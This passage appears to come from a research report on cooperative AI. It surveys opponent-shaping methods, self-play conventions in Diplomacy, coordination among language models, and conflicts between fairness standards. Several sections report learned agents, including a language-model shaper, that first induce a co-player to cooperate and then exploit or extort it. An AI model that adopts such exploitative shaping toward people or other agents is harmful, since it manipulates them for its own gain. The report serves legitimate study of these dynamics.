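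Later methods fix some of LOLA's problems. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the part of the derivative that LOLA drops. According to *LOQA* (2024), that method also blends LOLA with a more stable variant that has convergence guarantees, while *COLA* addresses LOLA's mistaken assumption that the co-player is an independent learner. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) makes the update independent of how the parameters encode the policy. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes that all three still need the co-player's payoffs and learning rule, and either its parameters or a model of its policy.

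### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a co-player's learning without second derivatives or the co-player's parameters. Their method uses advantages. An agent's advantage at step t, A¹(t), is the return it expects after both players act, minus the return it expected from that state before they acted.

Duque and colleagues assume that the co-player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ²), where Q² is the return it expects from each action. That return depends partly on how the agent will respond, so the agent can influence the co-player's choices through its own later behaviour. After some approximation, this leads to an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

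A¹(t) + βγ[γA¹(t − 1) + γ²A¹(t − 2) + …]A²(t).

The first term is the agent's usual reason to repeat an action. The bracket measures how well play has gone for the agent so far, giving recent steps the most weight. A²(t) is the co-player's current advantage, and β sets the weight of the whole added term. This term includes past steps because the co-player's earlier actions may have caused the agent's gains. If they did, it is in the agent's interest for those actions to benefit the co-player, and the agent can make that happen by acting in the co-player's favor now.

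Suppose γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for the co-player. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was 2 and earlier rounds contributed nothing, the modified advantage is −1 + 3.24β, so training reinforces cooperation if β is above about 0.31. If the previous round's advantage was −2, the modified advantage is −1 − 3.24β, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than it would with the unmodified advantage of −1.

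During training, the method needs both players' actions and rewards because a second critic has to estimate the co-player's advantages. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so shaping won't move agents away from one once they have fully settled there, even if that equilibrium is mutual defection.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the policy their agents learned, averaged over ten seeds, was close to tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce this, but no code had been released for that experiment, so they rebuilt the method. None of their six runs matched the published policy, though the fault may lie in their rebuilt version. Piche and colleagues got the method to work with language models, but several of them helped invent it, so an independent replication would still be valuable.

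### Treating the co-player's learning as the game

Another family of methods shapes co-players without differentiating through their learning. In M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), the shaping agent plays a larger game whose state is everyone's current policy. Its move is to choose its own policy for the next episode. The co-player then learns from that episode, and the shaping agent tries to maximise its own total reward over many episodes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes a successor called SHAPER, which uses one recurrent network for both the larger game and the individual episodes. The network's memory carries over between episodes, so it can track how the co-player is changing.

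These shapers can plan far beyond one learning step, but training them takes a lot of simulated experience. In Lee and colleagues' reproduction, M-FOS trained on about 4.2 million lifetimes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each containing many updates by the co-player. No real co-player will restart its learning millions of times, so the designer has to train the shaper with simulated learners and hope that real ones learn similarly.

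The most profitable policy against a learner is often extortion, which makes cooperation the co-player's best option while keeping most of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that fixed strategies can do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used in this report, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the other player, and never after mutual defection. A patient co-player does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 per round, compared with 1 from mutual defection. The extortioner then earns about 3.73.

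A shaper that keeps changing its policy can take even more. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament with the same payoffs. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and learners updated between matches. Their entry, DUOS, is a learned update rule that uses only the agent's own experience and payoff matrix. The table gives average rewards per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
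|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Independent learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | Independent learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| SHAPER | Independent learner | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA with a fitted model | Independent learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| M-FOS | SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| DUOS | DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |

By the end of its matches with DUOS, the independent learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The final policy couldn't have produced the 92.9% cooperation rate by itself, so DUOS must have first got the learner to cooperate and then exploited it.

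Shapers did much worse against one another. Across all pairings of the seven older shaping methods in the tournament, the mean reward was about 1.57, roughly half the reward for mutual cooperation. Only one pairing came close to mutual cooperation, with averages of 2.72 and 2.47. DUOS cooperated well with copies of itself, including copies from other training runs, but it had played against such copies in 30 to 40% of its training. Lee and colleagues gave both copies the average of their two rewards in those games, so DUOS's cooperation with copies is partly a product of shared rewards.

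### Cooperation from a mixed pool of co-players

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can learn to cooperate without a special mechanism for shaping how others learn. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator received −1. Each agent was a small recurrent network that took the whole history of the current game as input.

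Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had no labels for their co-players, so they had to work out from play what they were facing.

Weis and colleagues tested a standard actor-critic method, A2C, and a new method in which an agent learns to predict whole games and simulates 15 rounds ahead to estimate the value of its actions. Across ten random seeds, agents using either method converged to cooperation with other learning agents.

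Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection. In one, agents played only against other learning agents. In the other, they still faced the mixed pool but were given either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a signal that the co-player was a learning agent. An agent with this information can defect against learners and play the best response to each fixed strategy, so it doesn't need to adapt during a game.

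Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by a chain of steps, which they tested separately:

1. Agents that train against random fixed strategies learn to identify a co-player during a game and move towards a best response. Their parameters stay fixed within the game, but their behaviour adapts, so they act like fast learners.
2. Adaptation makes them vulnerable. When a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these adapters, it learned to extort it.
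3. Two extortioners then trained against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and training reinforced the change until both cooperated.

In the mixed pool, these effects would occur together. The fixed strategies would keep the agents adaptable, which would leave them open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion would push both sides towards cooperation. Snapshots from early in training are consistent with this account, as agents tried to extort one another at the start of a game and cooperated more later in it.

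The third step is the weakest. With A2C, pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back to defection, depending on the random seed. The second step also differed between the two methods. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation pays. The extortioner using the prediction-based method earned about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but less than it would have earned by cooperating fully.

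The two changes to the training are stronger evidence that the mixed pool matters than that this particular chain explains why it matters. An earlier method, COALA-PG, relied on a similar mixture of independent learners and shapers. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it and reproduced its success at shaping independent learners, but they did not reproduce the result of its mixed training.

### Language models that steer other language models

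Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the meta-game approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each chose its action by generating a single token. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt included a running count of outcomes so far, but it had no access to the learner's parameters or gradients.

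The shaper exploited the learner in every competitive game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for one-sided defection, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, two ordinary learners ended at 1 each. The shaper got 3.96 and its co-player got 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the other model cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. In Chicken, it reached the equilibrium that favored it, getting 2.98 to the learner's 1.01. Results were similar when the learner was initially more cooperative and when it was initially less cooperative.

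These were averages over five seeds. Giving an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode didn't produce the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players still ended at 1. The exploitation depended on the victim's slow learning, since the victim could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting.

The same method also led to good outcomes. In a repeated stag hunt, 90% of runs between ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare, and each player averaged 1.30. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the shaper led the learner to cooperate. The learner got 2.86, though its own payoffs had not changed.

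That last result shows that a designer can use one altered agent to improve the behaviour of another. But the shaper with unaltered rewards exploited the other model, so the result doesn't show that shaping makes selfish agents cooperative. The shaper rewarded with the sum of both payoffs had the opposite problem and ended up cooperating while the other model defected.

### Larger games and wider use

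The best result with more than two learners comes from Duque and colleagues, who trained seven agents in Commons Harvest, a game where apples grow back only if there are other apples nearby. In testing, five copies of an agent played with two greedy outsiders. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong exploiter scores 1, their method, Advantage Alignment, scored 1.63, and the best alternative scored 0.94. But 1.63 is the score of the best of ten seeds, so it doesn't show how well a typical run would do.

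The result also depended on β. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, agents guarded their own bushes and drove others away, and this policy did best in the tests. At 2, most runs produced agents that followed set paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush. This gave the highest return for the group but left the agents open to exploitation by greedy outsiders.

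With many players, the formula multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also uses this form. Because the sum doesn't distinguish the co-player that caused an earlier loss from the others, the added term can encourage the agent to harm a co-player that did nothing wrong after a different one defects.

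Other attempts at richer games have had mixed results. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), which shapes what co-players believe rather than their parameters, reports gains in controlled mixed-motive games. It also reports that in more complex games with hidden roles, the method was sensitive to the critic's quality and the gradients' scale. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues' DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary policy gradient, so it wasn't shaping its opponent. SHAPER did shape its opponent there, gaining 0.53 per step against an independent learner that lost 0.75.

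There is thus much better evidence that shapers can exploit a lone independent learner than that they can cooperate with each other. The chance to exploit such learners also gives owners a reason to adopt shaping, and the result when many do depends on the game. In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 against an independent learner, which scored −1.54. Two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each, and two independent learners scored −1.99 each. Each owner therefore gains by switching to LOLA whatever the other does, and both do better if both switch than if neither does.

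In the fishery, each owner also gains by switching, but when both do, their payoffs fall from 0.111 to 0.08, so the choice of learning rule has become a prisoner's dilemma. In Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, M-FOS got 3.91 against an independent learner, which got 0.98. When M-FOS met SHAPER, they mostly crashed, and got 0.06 and 0.26 respectively. An owner who expects to face M-FOS would therefore do better with the independent learner than with SHAPER. But in the same study's stag hunt, M-FOS and SHAPER got 3.97 each, out of a possible 4.

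Widespread shaping would therefore favour cooperation mainly where the players' interests are already close, or where shapers have trained against other shapers. When M-FOS trained only against independent learners, it exploited them but did badly against most other shapers in the prisoner's dilemma. Two M-FOS learners cooperated almost fully in the same game after a curriculum that increasingly paired them with each other. Owners who train their shapers separately have less reason to use such a curriculum, since training against independent learners is simpler and produces an agent that can exploit any independent learner it meets.

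## Self-play and partners trained elsewhere

Agents that cooperate well with the partners they trained with may fail with equally skilled partners trained elsewhere. In two-player zero-sum games, self-play can produce a policy that is safe against any opponent, but that guarantee doesn't hold when players have to match each other's choices.

Diplomacy gives a simple example. All players submit their orders at the same time. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Italy has one in Tyrolia, and both want to drive a German army out of Munich. One army can't dislodge another alone, so one ally must attack while the other orders its army to support that exact attack. If both attack or both support, Germany keeps Munich. Say that taking Munich is worth 2 to the attacker, and a weaker Germany is worth 1 to the supporter:

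| | Italy attacks | Italy supports |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **France supports** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is the same problem as in Bach or Stravinsky. Self-play can settle on either arrangement, and because both copies then expect it, nothing in training shows that the choice was arbitrary. *ConventionPlay* (2026) formalises a convention as a set of policies, any two of which can cooperate successfully, as two speakers of the same language can. A long game may require many conventions. If it has ten two-way choices and each training run settles each of them at random, two runs will agree on all ten only about once in 1,000 times.

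### DORA

The classic demonstration comes from Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. They trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games, on the version of Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a turn, so DORA can't consider them all. On each turn of a training game, it goes through these steps:

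1. One neural network proposes a short list of plausible orders for every player.
2. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions would be for each player.
3. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders.
4. It looks for better orders by changing those of a few neighbouring units, and adds any improvement to the list.
5. Both networks then train on the equilibrium and its estimated value.

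In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against five leading human players, including the one ranked first in the world on the site's ratings for that version. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices.

In the seven-player game, a player who wins outright scores 100%. In a draw, the players divide the 100% in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3% each. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent in games with six copies of another. The opponents included SearchBot (an earlier agent built on human games) and a version of their own agent that started from networks trained on human games.

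| Lone agent | Six co-players | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-initialised agent | 0.5% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

The human-initialised agent is better than SearchBot, since it does well when outnumbered and SearchBot does not. DORA and SearchBot can't be ranked this way, because each scores below 14.3% when it plays alone among copies of the other. The two DORA runs are the clearest case, because they used the same method with different random seeds and each still did badly among copies of the other. This is the expected result if the runs had reached different equilibria, with different conventions about who attacks,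 who supports and where.

The scores don't prove that either run reached an equilibrium, because these matches covered only a few of the policies a lone agent could switch to. DORA's method for computing equilibria also has no general guarantee of finding them with seven players. With only two runs, the result shows that incompatible outcomes can occur but not how often.

### Conventions or weak play?

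DORA may have done poorly partly because it missed good orders. The seven-player version used smaller networks than the two-player version to save computing time. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent without the search for better orders, and it scored 3.5% among six SearchBots. After a short period of further training with that search, it scored 8.0%. Better search might therefore have raised DORA's 11.0% too.

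More training sometimes lowered an agent's score, so weak play can't be the whole explanation. The human-initialised agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. This drop makes more sense if self-play was gradually replacing human conventions with others.

Another possible explanation is that the agent overfit to the positions that arise in its own games. Partners trained elsewhere lead the game into positions that the agent has rarely seen, where its estimates may be poor. DORA had this kind of weakness even in the two-player game, where the players have no common interest and so no convention to share. Although DORA had beaten top humans, an opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time. To separate the two causes, researchers could give a lone DORA accurate forecasts of its co-players' orders while leaving its estimates of positions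 unchanged. If its score recovered, that would indicate that mismatched expectations were the main problem.

Self-play does not always produce incompatible agents. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared driving agents from five training runs and found that they did about as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. This may be because lanes and junctions leave drivers with fewer arbitrary choices than Diplomacy players have. But all five runs used the same method, so the result is weaker evidence about how well cars from different companies would drive together.

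### Keeping self-play close to human play

If the future partners are human, a designer can use records of human play to decide which conventions an agent learns. Starting from those records isn't enough, because self-play can drift away from them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, instead kept a penalty in place throughout training. Each player *i* maximises

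uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is its expected reward and τᵢ, the anchor policy, is a network trained to imitate human players. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over the actions the player takes. It is zero if the player acts exactly as the anchor would, and grows when the player favours orders that humans rarely give. If the player expects a return of Q(a) from each action, the best policy chooses actions with probability proportional to

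τᵢ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

A small λ lets the player chase reward almost freely, and a large one makes it copy humans, including their mistakes.

The Munich example shows how the penalty can select an equilibrium. Suppose that humans playing France attack 90% of the time, and humans playing Italy support 90% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the opposite arrangement is still an equilibrium of the penalised game, with Italy attacking about 99.9% of the time and France only about 6%. With λ = 0.3, the only equilibrium left is the human arrangement, in which France attacks and Italy supports more than 99% of the time. So a moderate penalty can remove the unwanted convention and still let the players coordinate better than the people they imitate. With a very large λ, they would copy the human frequencies, and their orders would match on only 82% of turns.

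Bakhtin and colleagues used this objective to train an agent called Diplodocus, with a training loop much like DORA's. When Diplodocus plans a move, it models the other players as having penalties of various strengths, most of them larger than its own. It therefore predicts fairly human orders from them while choosing its own orders mainly for reward.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games.

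| Agent | Use of human games | Average score against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout self-play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout self-play | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained to respond best to imitated humans | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is fairly reliable, but the gap between BRBot and Diplodocus is not. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The tournament is therefore better evidence for using human games than for this particular way of using them. In a separate test with many kinds of agents, Diplodocus had a clearer advantage over BRBot. The Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. An agent that started from human play but had no penalty scored 15%, only slightly more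 than DORA's 13%.

Human data matter even more once players can talk, because self-play agents that invent their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, November 2022) introduced Cicero, which plays the full game with negotiation. Cicero combines a language model with planning and infers the other players' intentions from their messages. Its planner also penalizes departures from human play. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

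These results don't separate the effect of Cicero's messages from the effect of its moves. Still, Cicero played successfully with people it had not trained with, which DORA's method alone would not have achieved.

The approach needs a good record of human play in the same task, and many tasks have none. Later work needs less new data but still depends on human play. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model for Diplomacy without messages and report that it beat Cicero with 1.5% as much training data, though they estimated Cicero's data from its use of computing hardware. More importantly, their training examples came from DipNet, a network that imitates human players, and from a search that used DipNet as its anchor.

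The approach also assumes that future partners will resemble the people in the record. An agent's success with one population is weak evidence of how it will do with another. The human-initialised agent of 2021, for example, did well among SearchBots and badly among DORAs. The people in the record also need to follow the same conventions. If half of the French players in the Munich example attack and half support, and the Italian players are equally divided, the penalty no longer favours either arrangement. Pooling driving data from countries that drive on different sides of the road would cause the same problem.

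### Language models and shared human text

Language models may help overcome the shortage of data. Separately trained models learn from much of the same human writing, so they might share conventions even for tasks with no record of human play.

General-purpose models have quickly become able to play Diplomacy. In early 2025, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal version with a single player. A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 models in the full game, and even models with 24 billion parameters could play through to a win. These results don't show whether models share conventions, which smaller games test more directly.

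*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which the players have identical interests, so any failure comes from poor coordination rather than conflict. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal that a wall hides from Bob, who has to guess what it is. A correct guess adds 10 to their shared score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without affecting the score, or she can remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5. A pair that agrees on what the light means scores 10. A pair with no agreement should remove the wall, which guarantees 5.

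Five models each wrote programs for playing both roles, and the researchers paired the programs in three ways. The other two games in the table are versions of Tiny Hanabi, in which the first player's action can reveal their card to the second player. A cautious pair can guarantee a score of 8 in either version.

| Game | Program with itself | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
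|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good conventions | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best convention | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |

In Cat & Dog, programs from different models did about as badly as if they had assigned meanings to the light at random, which would give an average of 0. The models used their knowledge of language, but in different ways. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and so matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is also unreliable because it can change with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Agreement within a model doesn't ensure agreement across models. Programs from Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10 with one another but averaged −1.63 with programs from other models.

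Shared training data helped in the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good conventions, because nearly every model matched A with card 1 and C with card 2. In the other version, the best convention reverses this match. Some programs used the reversed match and others kept the alphabetical one, so mixed pairs scored less than the 8 from cautious play. Shared training data therefore help when they make the same good answer obvious to everyone.

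More capable models don't reliably avoid the problem. When Hayler and colleagues had models choose Alice's action directly, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time at high reasoning effort and never at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at high effort, although the older GPT-5.2 had removed it about 75% of the time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models that were told their partners were copies of themselves. Only two consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark in two-player games, and performance fell substantially in teams of four or more.

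Results are somewhat better in longer games with more context. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, self-play agents trained with reinforcement learning score about 24 out of 25 together and much less with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested mixed teams of two language models. The models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 when each played with copies of itself, and the mixed teams scored between those figures. This result is encouraging but preliminary, since it involves only one pair of models. The language models' lower scores also suggest that they rely less on the elaborate conventions that help specialised agents play well together but make them play poorly with strangers.

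Agents that can talk can agree on a convention before they need it, but they don't always do so. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models a maze to solve together, with half of the map hidden from each. Most of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The odds of a disagreement were about 40% lower for pairs of the same model than for mixed pairs, but identical models still misunderstood each other at times. In one game, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row.

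Scores depended heavily on which model sent the opening message. OpenAI's o3 tended to begin by defining a coordinate system and stating where the route started. When o3 went first with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini as its partner, the pair scored 0.77, where 1 is a complete solution. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, they scored 0.62, partly because o3 tended to imitate its partner's less precise style.

Owners could also agree in advance on general principles for their agents. Hayler and colleagues tested a short instruction that tells models to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. All 16 pairings of four models as Alice and Bob scored exactly 5 in Cat & Dog when given this instruction. But it made agents too cautious in a similar game of ten rounds, where players have time to establish a convention. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell from about 83 points to 50 because they gave up points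 for certainty in every round. The instruction also doesn't help agents choose between conventions that favour different players. France and Italy would each prefer to take Munich themselves, so they may disagree about which arrangement is fair even if they can talk.

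## Disagreement over how to divide the gains

Agents that all want to cooperate can still fail if there are several good ways to do it and each favours a different agent. A commitment to fairness may not help, because reasonable people disagree about what is fair.

A lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky shows the difficulty. The row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky.

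| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the original version, a shared coin flip was the obvious solution for a fair-minded pair. Here the coin flip gives the Bach fan 3 on average and the Stravinsky fan 1.5. The Bach fan can object that always going to Bach would give a higher total payoff, and the Stravinsky fan can object that always going to Stravinsky would be more equal.

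### Three welfare functions

A welfare function scores each outcome by how well it serves the group. Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected payoffs, measured relative to what each gets if they fail to agree, which is 0 here.

| Arrangement | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

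Utilitarian welfare is the sum, V₁ + V₂, so a unit of payoff counts the same whoever receives it. Egalitarian welfare is the lower of the two payoffs, min(V₁, V₂), so it puts the worst-off player first. Nash welfare is the product, V₁ × V₂. If the players go to Bach with probability p, the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2.

The product is based on the principle that the units of each player's payoffs shouldn't matter. Suppose we multiply all the Stravinsky fan's payoffs by ten, so that Bach is worth (4, 10) and Stravinsky (2, 20). The sum now favours Stravinsky, by 22 to 14, and the lower payoff favours Bach, by 4 to 2. Both recommendations are reversed, but the product still favours the fair coin. Nash showed in 1950 that, if players can randomise, only the product meets this condition along with three others: the outcome must be Pareto-optimal, the rule must treat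 the players alike, and removing options the rule wouldn't have chosen must not change its choice.

This is a good argument for the product when nobody can compare one player's payoffs with another's. It is weaker when the payoffs can be compared, as with hours of waiting time, because the product then ignores useful information.

Welfare functions can at least rule out some equilibria. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) give the example of a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second outcome has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum, so a player who insists on it can't appeal to any of these principles. In the lopsided concert game, however, each arrangement in the table can be justified by some principle.

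### Agents trained to different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when owners train their agents separately and then have them play each other. They used four games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game, the repeated concert game above, and a new version of the Coin Game in which the players can disagree about what is fair.

They also used two learning methods, LOLA and a form of tit-for-tat for games with many steps. LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, has no explicit welfare function. The tit-for-tat method trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise a chosen welfare function, and a separate punishment policy to minimise the co-player's reward. The agent starts with its cooperative policy and switches to the punishment policy if it detects that the co-player has deviated. Some agents used the sum of the rewards as their welfare function,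 and others used an "inequity-averse" measure, which is the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a draft from earlier in 2021, give average payoffs per round in the concert game over 40 training runs:

| Method and pairing | Bach fan | Stravinsky fan |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
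| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both on the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both on the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA's self-play payoffs cluster around (4, 1), (3, 1.5) and (2, 2). Its agents remember only the previous round, which limits them to always going to Bach, alternating, or always going to Stravinsky, respectively. Each run settles on one of these, and agents from different runs often fail to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, all the separately trained LOLA pairs cooperated.

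The payoffs were the same whichever player held which standard, so selfishness doesn't explain the zeros in the last row. If the Bach fan's agent is inequity-averse and the Stravinsky fan's agent maximises the sum, each agent offers the other player's favourite concert, and they still never meet.

The failure was complete partly because the agents were simple. Nothing in their policies allowed them to give way, so they failed to coordinate for 100 rounds. The good results for agents with the same standard may also look better than they should. In the final paper, Stastny and colleagues report discarding some runs that were trained on the sum but learned the equal outcome instead. Two owners who had agreed only to maximise the sum could therefore still end up with incompatible agents.

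### Mistaking another standard for defection

In the new version of the Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The players must move onto the "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while the "disagreement" coin can be collected only by the player whose colour it matches. The total reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coin together, but one player then benefits more than the other. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the poorer player can therefore sometimes take a disagreement coin.

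Suppose the poorer player's agent follows this standard and its partner maximises the sum. The partner expects them to take the cooperation coin together, but sees the other agent collect a coin for itself. The partner's standard counts this as defection, so it starts punishing the other agent. Stastny and colleagues observed such punishment in their experiments. Agents with the same standard did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play, and agents with different standards did much worse.

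A principled demand is hard to tell from a selfish one because both can lead to the same behaviour. A Bach fan who always goes to Bach may be maximising the sum of the two payoffs or only its own. Insisting on a favourite concert can also look like punishment. If each player must always attend the same concert, choosing its own favourite limits the other's payoff the most. The Stravinsky fan gets at most 1 if the Bach fan always goes to Bach, and the Bach fan gets at most 2 if the Stravinsky fan always goes to Stravinsky.

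Disagreement does more harm when agents punish deviations more harshly. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each welfare function has optimal policies that punish any deviation forever. The threat of this punishment keeps cooperation stable between agents with the same welfare function. If two agents follow such policies but have different welfare functions, cooperation breaks down permanently, and each eventually gets no more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it with a fixed action.

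### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. A norm here consists of the policies it permits, a rule for detecting deviations, and a punishment for them. Their version of tit-for-tat works as follows:

1. The owner gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent picks one and plays the policy that maximises it.
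2. If the co-player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its own set.
3. If the co-player is defecting rather than following another welfare function, the agent punishes it.

An agent can prevent the mistake described above by checking whether the other agent is following a different standard before punishing it. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no standard in common. If both agents accept both standards and pick again at random after each mismatch, they have an even chance of agreeing each time, so on average they mismatch only once before agreeing.

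Flexibility has a price, however. The draft describes a version in which agents announce their sets before playing. If the sets overlap, the agents pick a shared standard at random. If not, each follows the standard that favours it. The payoffs, with the Bach fan choosing the row, are:

| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
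| **Both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both are flexible, the Bach fan can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accepting only the sum, and the Stravinsky fan can raise its own from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse standard. If both insist, they get nothing. Choosing whether to insist is therefore a game of Chicken. For either player, insisting is the better choice if the probability that the other insists is below 1/3. If the players didn't care which concert they attended, accepting every standard would always be best.

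No policy can escape this trade-off entirely. If each standard's policies form an equilibrium, then by definition an agent whose co-player is committed to another standard can't earn more than it would by adopting that standard too. The Bach fan can therefore earn at most 2, and the Stravinsky fan at most 1, when the co-player insists on its own favourite. Stastny and colleagues argue that a policy that exceeds this limit against other standards must itself be exploitable.

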